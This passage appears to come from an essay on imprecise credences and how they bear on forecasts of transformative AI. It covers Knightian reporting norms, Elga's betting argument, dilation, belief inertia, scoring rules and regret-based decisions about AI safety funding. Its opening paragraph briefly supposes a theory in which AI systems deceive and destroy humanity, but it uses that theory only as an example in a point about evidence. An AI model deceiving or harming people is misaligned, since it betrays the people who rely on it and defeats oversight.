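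*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* gives a reason why more evidence might not help. Suppose one theory implies that AI systems will deceive and destroy us, and another implies that our institutions will keep them safe. If both theories predict the same present-day events, those events have a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't favour either theory. A reader objected that astronomers who saw a Moon-sized meteor approaching could predict the result without having seen such an impact before. The author agreed, because everyone accepts the physics of impacts, but thought that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. This is the same contrast as with climate sensitivity. But disagreeing about the mechanism doesn't imply that rival views of AI always predict the same present, and the superforecasters and experts gave quite different probabilities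 to the AI results of 2025.

### Two ways of reporting ignorance

Some of the disagreement may be about how to report a belief. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) distinguished "inside view norms", under which people report what their own model of the world implies, from "Knightian norms", under which they first adjust for gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might report a near-zero chance of it under inside view norms, and 10% to 30% under Knightian norms.

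Ngo thinks the adjustment makes sense because people often lack the right concepts. Two hundred years ago, someone who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science they knew without thinking of computer science.

When a speaker who follows inside view norms announces a 90% chance of catastrophe, a listener who follows Knightian norms takes it as a claim to see the future better than anyone can. The two then argue about foresight instead of AI. Ngo had this trouble in his debates with Yudkowsky. He recommends describing the model instead of giving a number, for example by saying that one sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. The listener can then examine those ways and decide how much to discount the model.

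One commenter doubted that better wording would be enough, since people such as Cowen also disagree with Yudkowsky about how to reason. Another pointed out that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if we had reason to be optimistic without it. Discounting a forecast means moving toward a prior.

According to Ngo, the best report under Knightian norms is "X% true, Y% false and Z% unknown". People often count the unknown part as false because they think the other side has the burden of proof. Ngo admits to doing this himself and calls it unprincipled.

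The habit of counting what is unknown as either true or false could explain much of the gap between 1% and 50%. Suppose someone's reasoning about transformative AI within ten years supports 1% for arrival and 50% against it, and leaves 49% unknown. They report 1% if they count the unknown part as false and 50% if they count it as true. Two people could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still report 1% and 50%, because they disagree about which side has the burden of proof.

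### Sets of probabilities

Philosophers can keep the unknown part separate by representing a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), by Seamus Bradley, describes this model. Each function gives every claim a number and obeys the laws of probability. The person's credence in a claim is the set of numbers the functions give it. When the person learns something, they update every function by Bayes' rule. One claim counts as more likely than another only if every function gives it a higher number.

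Someone who reports X% for, Y% against and the rest unknown has an imprecise credence from X% to (100 − Y)%. For example, 1% for, 50% against and 49% unknown gives a range of 1% to 50%.

The range alone leaves out some of what the person believes. Suppose the functions assign arrival before 2030 a probability between 1% and 20%, and arrival before 2040 a probability between 5% and 60%. The ranges overlap, but every function makes arrival before 2040 at least as likely as arrival before 2030, so the person is sure that it is.

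New evidence can widen a probability range before narrowing it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes a range of 1% to 50% into 9% to 91%. Evidence with a ratio of 1,000 changes the original range into 91% to 99.9%.

The philosopher James Joyce, one of the best-known defenders of imprecise credences, distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. After a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, we have a lot of evidence and it is evenly balanced. For a coin that nobody has tossed, we have hardly any. If we had to give a single probability of heads, it would be 50% for both coins. Joyce would give exactly 50% for the tested coin and a range for the untested one.

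People's choices often seem to reflect this difference. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A set of probability functions that gives red exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3 does fit, if people judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning. That probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

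Defenders of precise credences reply that these credences can represent the weight of evidence too, by how far new evidence would move them. Under Laplace's rule, one head raises the probability of heads from 50% to 67% for the untested coin, while one more head raises it only from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin. This is a good reply to Halpern's point about the two coins, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin.

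Someone who holds a range of probabilities instead of a single number can also decline to bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if transformative AI arrives. A person whose credence is exactly 20% will buy the ticket below $20 and sell it above $20, so they will trade at any other price. A person whose credence ranges from 1% to 50% will buy below $1 and sell above $50, but can decline to trade in between. For someone who accepts Keynes's view that we simply do not know, this is a more natural attitude than always being ready to trade.

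A set of probability functions can also handle van Fraassen's cube factory. If it contains the functions that are uniform in length, area and volume, the chance that a side is at most half a foot runs from 1/8 to 1/2, whether we ask about length, area or volume. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that rational credences should protect people from sure losses, allow them to learn, and not depend on irrelevant details of presentation, and that imprecise credences do this better than precise ones.

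Ranges also arise when people know the chance of each step but not how the steps are related. If ten steps each have a 93% chance and are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 48%. If we know nothing about how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 30%, when the failures never coincide, to 93%, when they always do.

Averaging can also hide a point on which all the forecasters agree. Suppose one forecaster gives a technical breakthrough and a permissive government a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both think the two events are independent. The average for each event is 1/2, so the chance of both would be 25% if they were independent. But the forecasters' probabilities that both events happen are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to about 28%. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the events are correlated, though both forecasters think they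 aren't.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known attack on imprecise credences is the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Elga rejects them because he thinks no sensible rule connects them to action. He concedes that they are very tempting at first. For example, if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems absurd to insist on an exact probability that toothpaste comes next.

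Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. We offer them two bets, one right after the other, and they know that both are coming.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

If the chance of rain is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, and bet B has one of 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking when p is below 60%, and bet B when p is above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence will take at least one of them. But as p goes from 10% to 80%, the value of A falls from $12.50 to −$5 and the value of B rises from −$7.50 to $10. If the person may refuse any bet that has a negative expected value under some function in the set, they may refuse both and give up the $5 that the two bets together guarantee.

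The same thing can happen with a credence of 1% to 50% that transformative AI will arrive. For example, one bet could lose $30 if it arrives and win $15 otherwise, and the other could win $35 if it arrives and lose $10 otherwise.

Elga considers several ways out. The person could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to them, and evidence too vague to determine a credence of 45% seems too vague to determine that price. Refusing bet A could instead narrow the person's credence to between 60% and 80%, so that they accept bet B. On that view, choosing to wear a raincoat would be a reason to become more confident of rain. The person could also plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that if they care only about money, B offers them the same gains and losses whether or not they have already refused A, so the refusal can't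 make it irrational to refuse B.

Elga's list left out a good answer. Suppose a person judges every option by its lowest expected value and thinks ahead. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, while both bets together are certain to bring $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end with nothing. Knowing this, they accept A and then B. Other philosophers pointed out that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets, and Elga accepted the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

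The rule has unattractive results in other problems, and some defenders of sets prefer to say that refusing both bets is permissible after all. They liken it to other choices between things that are hard to compare. A person who can't rank two careers may make a series of reasonable decisions that leaves them worse off than another series would have, and nobody concludes that the careers had exact values.

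The argument still has supporters in debates about the far future. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, recommends Elga's paper and uses its conclusion against people who think we should have imprecise credences because we are unaware of many possible outcomes. But the bets show at most that some ways of acting on a set of probabilities are bad. Someone who knows both bets will be offered can accept them together and get the $5 without settling on one chance of rain.

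### Evidence that makes a credence vaguer

The philosopher Roger White found a strange result about learning. Suppose our credence that bloxors are greeblic, an example from Scott Alexander, covers the whole range from 0 to 100%. A friend who knows the answer writes the true statement ("they are" or "they aren't") on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "they are" facing up. How confident should we be that it landed heads?

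Before the toss, our credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now that we see the side saying that bloxors are greeblic, we know the coin landed heads if they are and tails if they aren't, so our credence in heads has to equal our credence that bloxors are greeblic. It has gone from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%. Seeing the other side would have given the same range. Philosophers call this widening dilation. White finds it absurd to start at 50% while knowing that our credence will become completely vague whichever side we see.

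Defenders answer that the two results give the same range for heads, but the values in that range go with different beliefs about bloxors. A function that gives greeblic bloxors 90% moves to 90% for heads after "they are" and to 10% after "they aren't". These average to 50%, which is the probability every function in the set gave heads at the start. Nobody finds it odd that a person with a precise credence of 90% that bloxors are greeblic would change their mind about the coin after seeing it.

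This seems right, but dilation has a practical drawback. Suppose we can bet on heads, winning $11 or losing $10. Before looking at the coin, the bet has an expected value of 50 cents. After looking, its expected value could be anything from −$10 to $11, and someone who judges by the worst case will turn it down. That person would pay up to 50 cents not to look. Someone who maximises expected value with a precise credence never has this reason to avoid free information.

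### Credences that never move

A person whose credence in an event ranges from 0 to 100% can't learn from evidence about it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises a probability of about 0.1% to 9%, 1% to 50%, and 50% to 99%. Every value between 0 and 100% is still in the range, because some lower starting value has moved up to it. The same happens with stronger evidence. This problem, known as belief inertia, is awkward for anyone who uses the widest possible range to represent ignorance about AGI, since no amount of progress or stagnation would change the range.

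The statistician Peter Walley accepted this inertia as a consequence of starting with no opinion at all, and noted that ranges slightly narrower than 0 to 100% can still lead to useful conclusions. Others say that it is never reasonable to hold the full range, or that we should drop probability functions that made the evidence extremely improbable. Bradley argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets of probability functions.

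If we cut off the ends of the range from 0 to 1, learning is possible, but what we learn depends on where we cut. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a credence range of 1% to 99% becomes 91% to nearly 100%, while a range of 0.1% to 99.9% becomes 50% to nearly 100%. The two starting ranges look almost equally humble, but only the first leads to confidence. The choice of the lowest number in the set therefore affects the conclusion just as the choice of a prior does for someone who gives a single number.

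### Scoring a range

Another objection concerns accuracy. Pettigrew's defence of 50% uses a squared-error score, in which lower is better. There are three obvious ways to apply this score to a credence that ranges from 1% to 50%.

| Way of scoring the range | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The worst score in the range | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| The average score, all values counting equally | 0.575 | 0.085 |
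| The best score in the range | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

Suppose we judge a range of 1% to 50% by its Brier score, where lower is better. If we use the range's worst score, a precise 50% does better when the event happens and equally well when it doesn't, since it scores 0.25 either way. If we use the average score, the midpoint, 25.5%, does better in both cases, scoring 0.555 if the event happens and 0.065 if it doesn't. Using the best score makes the range look good, but it also gives a range of 0 to 100% a perfect score whatever happens, even though that range gives no information about how likely the event is.

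Miriam Schoenfield has argued that people who care only about accuracy can't require imprecise credences and will struggle even to permit them, because under reasonable conditions on how accuracy is scored, some precise credence always does at least as well as an imprecise one.

The best answer is that the argument assumes too much by giving every state of mind a single score for each outcome. People who hold imprecise credences deny that such states can always be ranked, just as they deny that claims can always be ranked by likelihood. They can also say that a credence should reflect the evidence, and that a precise 25.5% adds a judgement that the evidence doesn't contain. But this answer makes forecasters harder to judge, because we use scores to find out who forecasts well, and a person who says "1% to 50%" will have little to explain whatever happens.

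Carr (2019) proposes keeping precise credences and adding uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports. A person could hold 25.5% while thinking it equally likely that the evidence supports 1% and that it supports 50%. Carr concludes that "anything mushy can do, sharp can do better". This distinguishes the tested coin from the untested one, and the person's credence can be scored. But they would bet the same way as someone who is sure that the evidence supports 25.5%, and Halpern wanted a difference in betting.

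### Deciding without one number

Halpern thought the biggest gap in Davidson's report was that it didn't connect the forecast to any decision. He suggested a decision rule he had developed with Samantha Leung. Each probability function gets a weight, which evidence raises or lowers. An action's regret under a function is how much worse we expect it to be than the best available action. We multiply each regret by the function's weight, find the largest product for each action, and choose the action whose largest product is smallest.

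Davidson illustrated this with a choice about funding research on AI safety, where the numbers show how good each result would be.

| | Value of investing | Value of not investing |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI is near | 3 | 1 |
| If AGI is far away | 0 | 1 |

Suppose there are five probability functions with equal weight. Four assign probability 1 to AGI being far away, and one assigns probability 1 to its being near. Averaged over the five, investing is worth 3/5 and not investing is worth 1, so expected value favours not investing. Investing has a regret of 1 under the first four functions, and not investing has a regret of 3 − 1 = 2 under the fifth. The largest regret is smaller for investing, so Halpern's rule favours investing.

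Averaging the functions gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, and investing has the higher expected value only above 1/3, so averaging favours not investing. The regret rule favours investing, and it ignores how many functions agree. With 400 functions on the "far" side instead of four, the average would drop to 0.25% and the regret rule would still favour investing. In this choice, it favours the same option as a credence of 50% would. Ignoring the number of functions is an advantage if that number is arbitrary, as the number of ways to divide up the possibilities often is, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which functions belong in the set.

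Weights limit that power. If new evidence is three times as probable if AGI is far away as if it is near, the weight of the fifth function falls to a third of the others. The weighted regret of not investing is then 2/3, compared with 1 for investing, so the rule switches to not investing. People who use the rule can therefore learn from experience, and its advice approaches that of expected value as the weights concentrate on one function.

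Adding an option that nobody takes can change what the regret rule recommends, which cannot happen with averaging. Suppose we add a third option, worth 0 if AGI is near and 3 if it is far away. With equal weights, the largest regret is now 3 for investing, 2 for not investing and 3 for the new option, so the rule now recommends not investing.

Other rules for acting on a set of probabilities lead to different choices. In the example, a precaution fully prevents a $100 billion loss if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and the most a person should pay for it depends on both the rule and the credence. The table also shows a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives.

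| Credence and rule | Most to pay for the precaution | Most to pay for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, expected value | $1 billion | $1 |
| 50%, expected value | $50 billion | $50 |
| 1% to 50%, act only if every function agrees | buy below $1 billion, refuse above $50 billion, otherwise either | buy below $1, refuse above $50, otherwise either |
| 1% to 50%, best worst case | $50 billion | $1 |
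| 1% to 50%, least regret | $25.5 billion | $25.50 |

Someone with a range of 1% to 50% who plans for the worst case acts as if the probability were 50% when arrival would lose them money and 1% when it would make them money. This may be sensible caution, but an observer who saw only one of the two purchases would guess the wrong credence. When there are two options and equal weights, choosing by least regret always gives the same result as using the midpoint of the range, which Elga thought defeated the purpose of having a range.

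DiGiovanni prefers the rule that requires every function to agree. One of his examples is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, or it could hand the lead to careless developers, and he imagines a credence of 45–65% that it would help. Suppose a public letter in favour of a pause gains another 6,000 signatures, which is slight evidence that a pause would help, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The range rises to 47–67%, which still includes 50%, so the person still has no verdict. Someone who started with a credence of exactly 50% would now support a pause.

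Critics object that this rule leaves too many choices undecided. DiGiovanni replies that it does settle ordinary matters, since walking blindly into traffic is a bad choice under every reasonable function. DiGiovanni adds that where the rule doesn't settle a choice, people can decide on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant effects. That may work for a donor choosing between charities, but a government setting an AI safety budget would still need to pick an amount between $1 billion and $50 billion.

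### What a range does to 1% and 50%

If the evidence about transformative AI within ten years supports the whole range from 1% to 50%, then someone who says 1% and someone who says 50% make the same mistake. Each picks one number from the range without a reason to drop the others. On this view, neither has grounds to call the other less reasonable. Permissivism differs in holding that the evidence might allow each of them to keep their number.

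A narrower range can exclude 50%. Davidson's forecasts for AGI by 2036 run from 1.5% to 8.9% if we count calendar years from 1956 as trials and vary the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100. Someone who accepts all of these forecasts and won't choose between them has an imprecise credence, but can still say that 50% is too high. However, the range stops at 8.9% only because Davidson judged that the first-trial probability should go no higher than 1/100.

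If we allow every possible first-trial probability, the range for 2036 runs from 0 to 20%. In 1956, the same set would have given 0 to 100% for the following 16 years. The 64 years of failure since then have lowered the top to 20% but left the bottom at 0, so belief inertia affects only the lower end. If we also admit the combination of Davidson's bolder hypotheses that gave 54%, the range includes 50% again.

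Asking whether 50% belongs in the range is therefore much the same as asking whether 50% is reasonable. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary, and that someone who writes 45% to 65% could have written 42% to 66%. He still thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number, which is fair when its exact ends don't matter. But they do matter if a critic wants to exclude 50%, and the critic then has to explain why the top of the range is 40% and not 55%.

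The ends also move with evidence. Davidson's model leaves out the evidence from what AI systems can do. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of AGI by 2036, the range from 1.5% to 8.9% becomes 13% to 49%, which barely excludes 50%. Counting from the end of 2026, if nobody has built AGI by then, the range is 0.9% to 5.6%, and a ratio of about 17 raises its top to 50%. People may find it as hard to agree on the ratio as on the prior. If we can say only that the ratio lies between 2 and 20, the range from 0.9% to 5.6% becomes about 2% to 54%.
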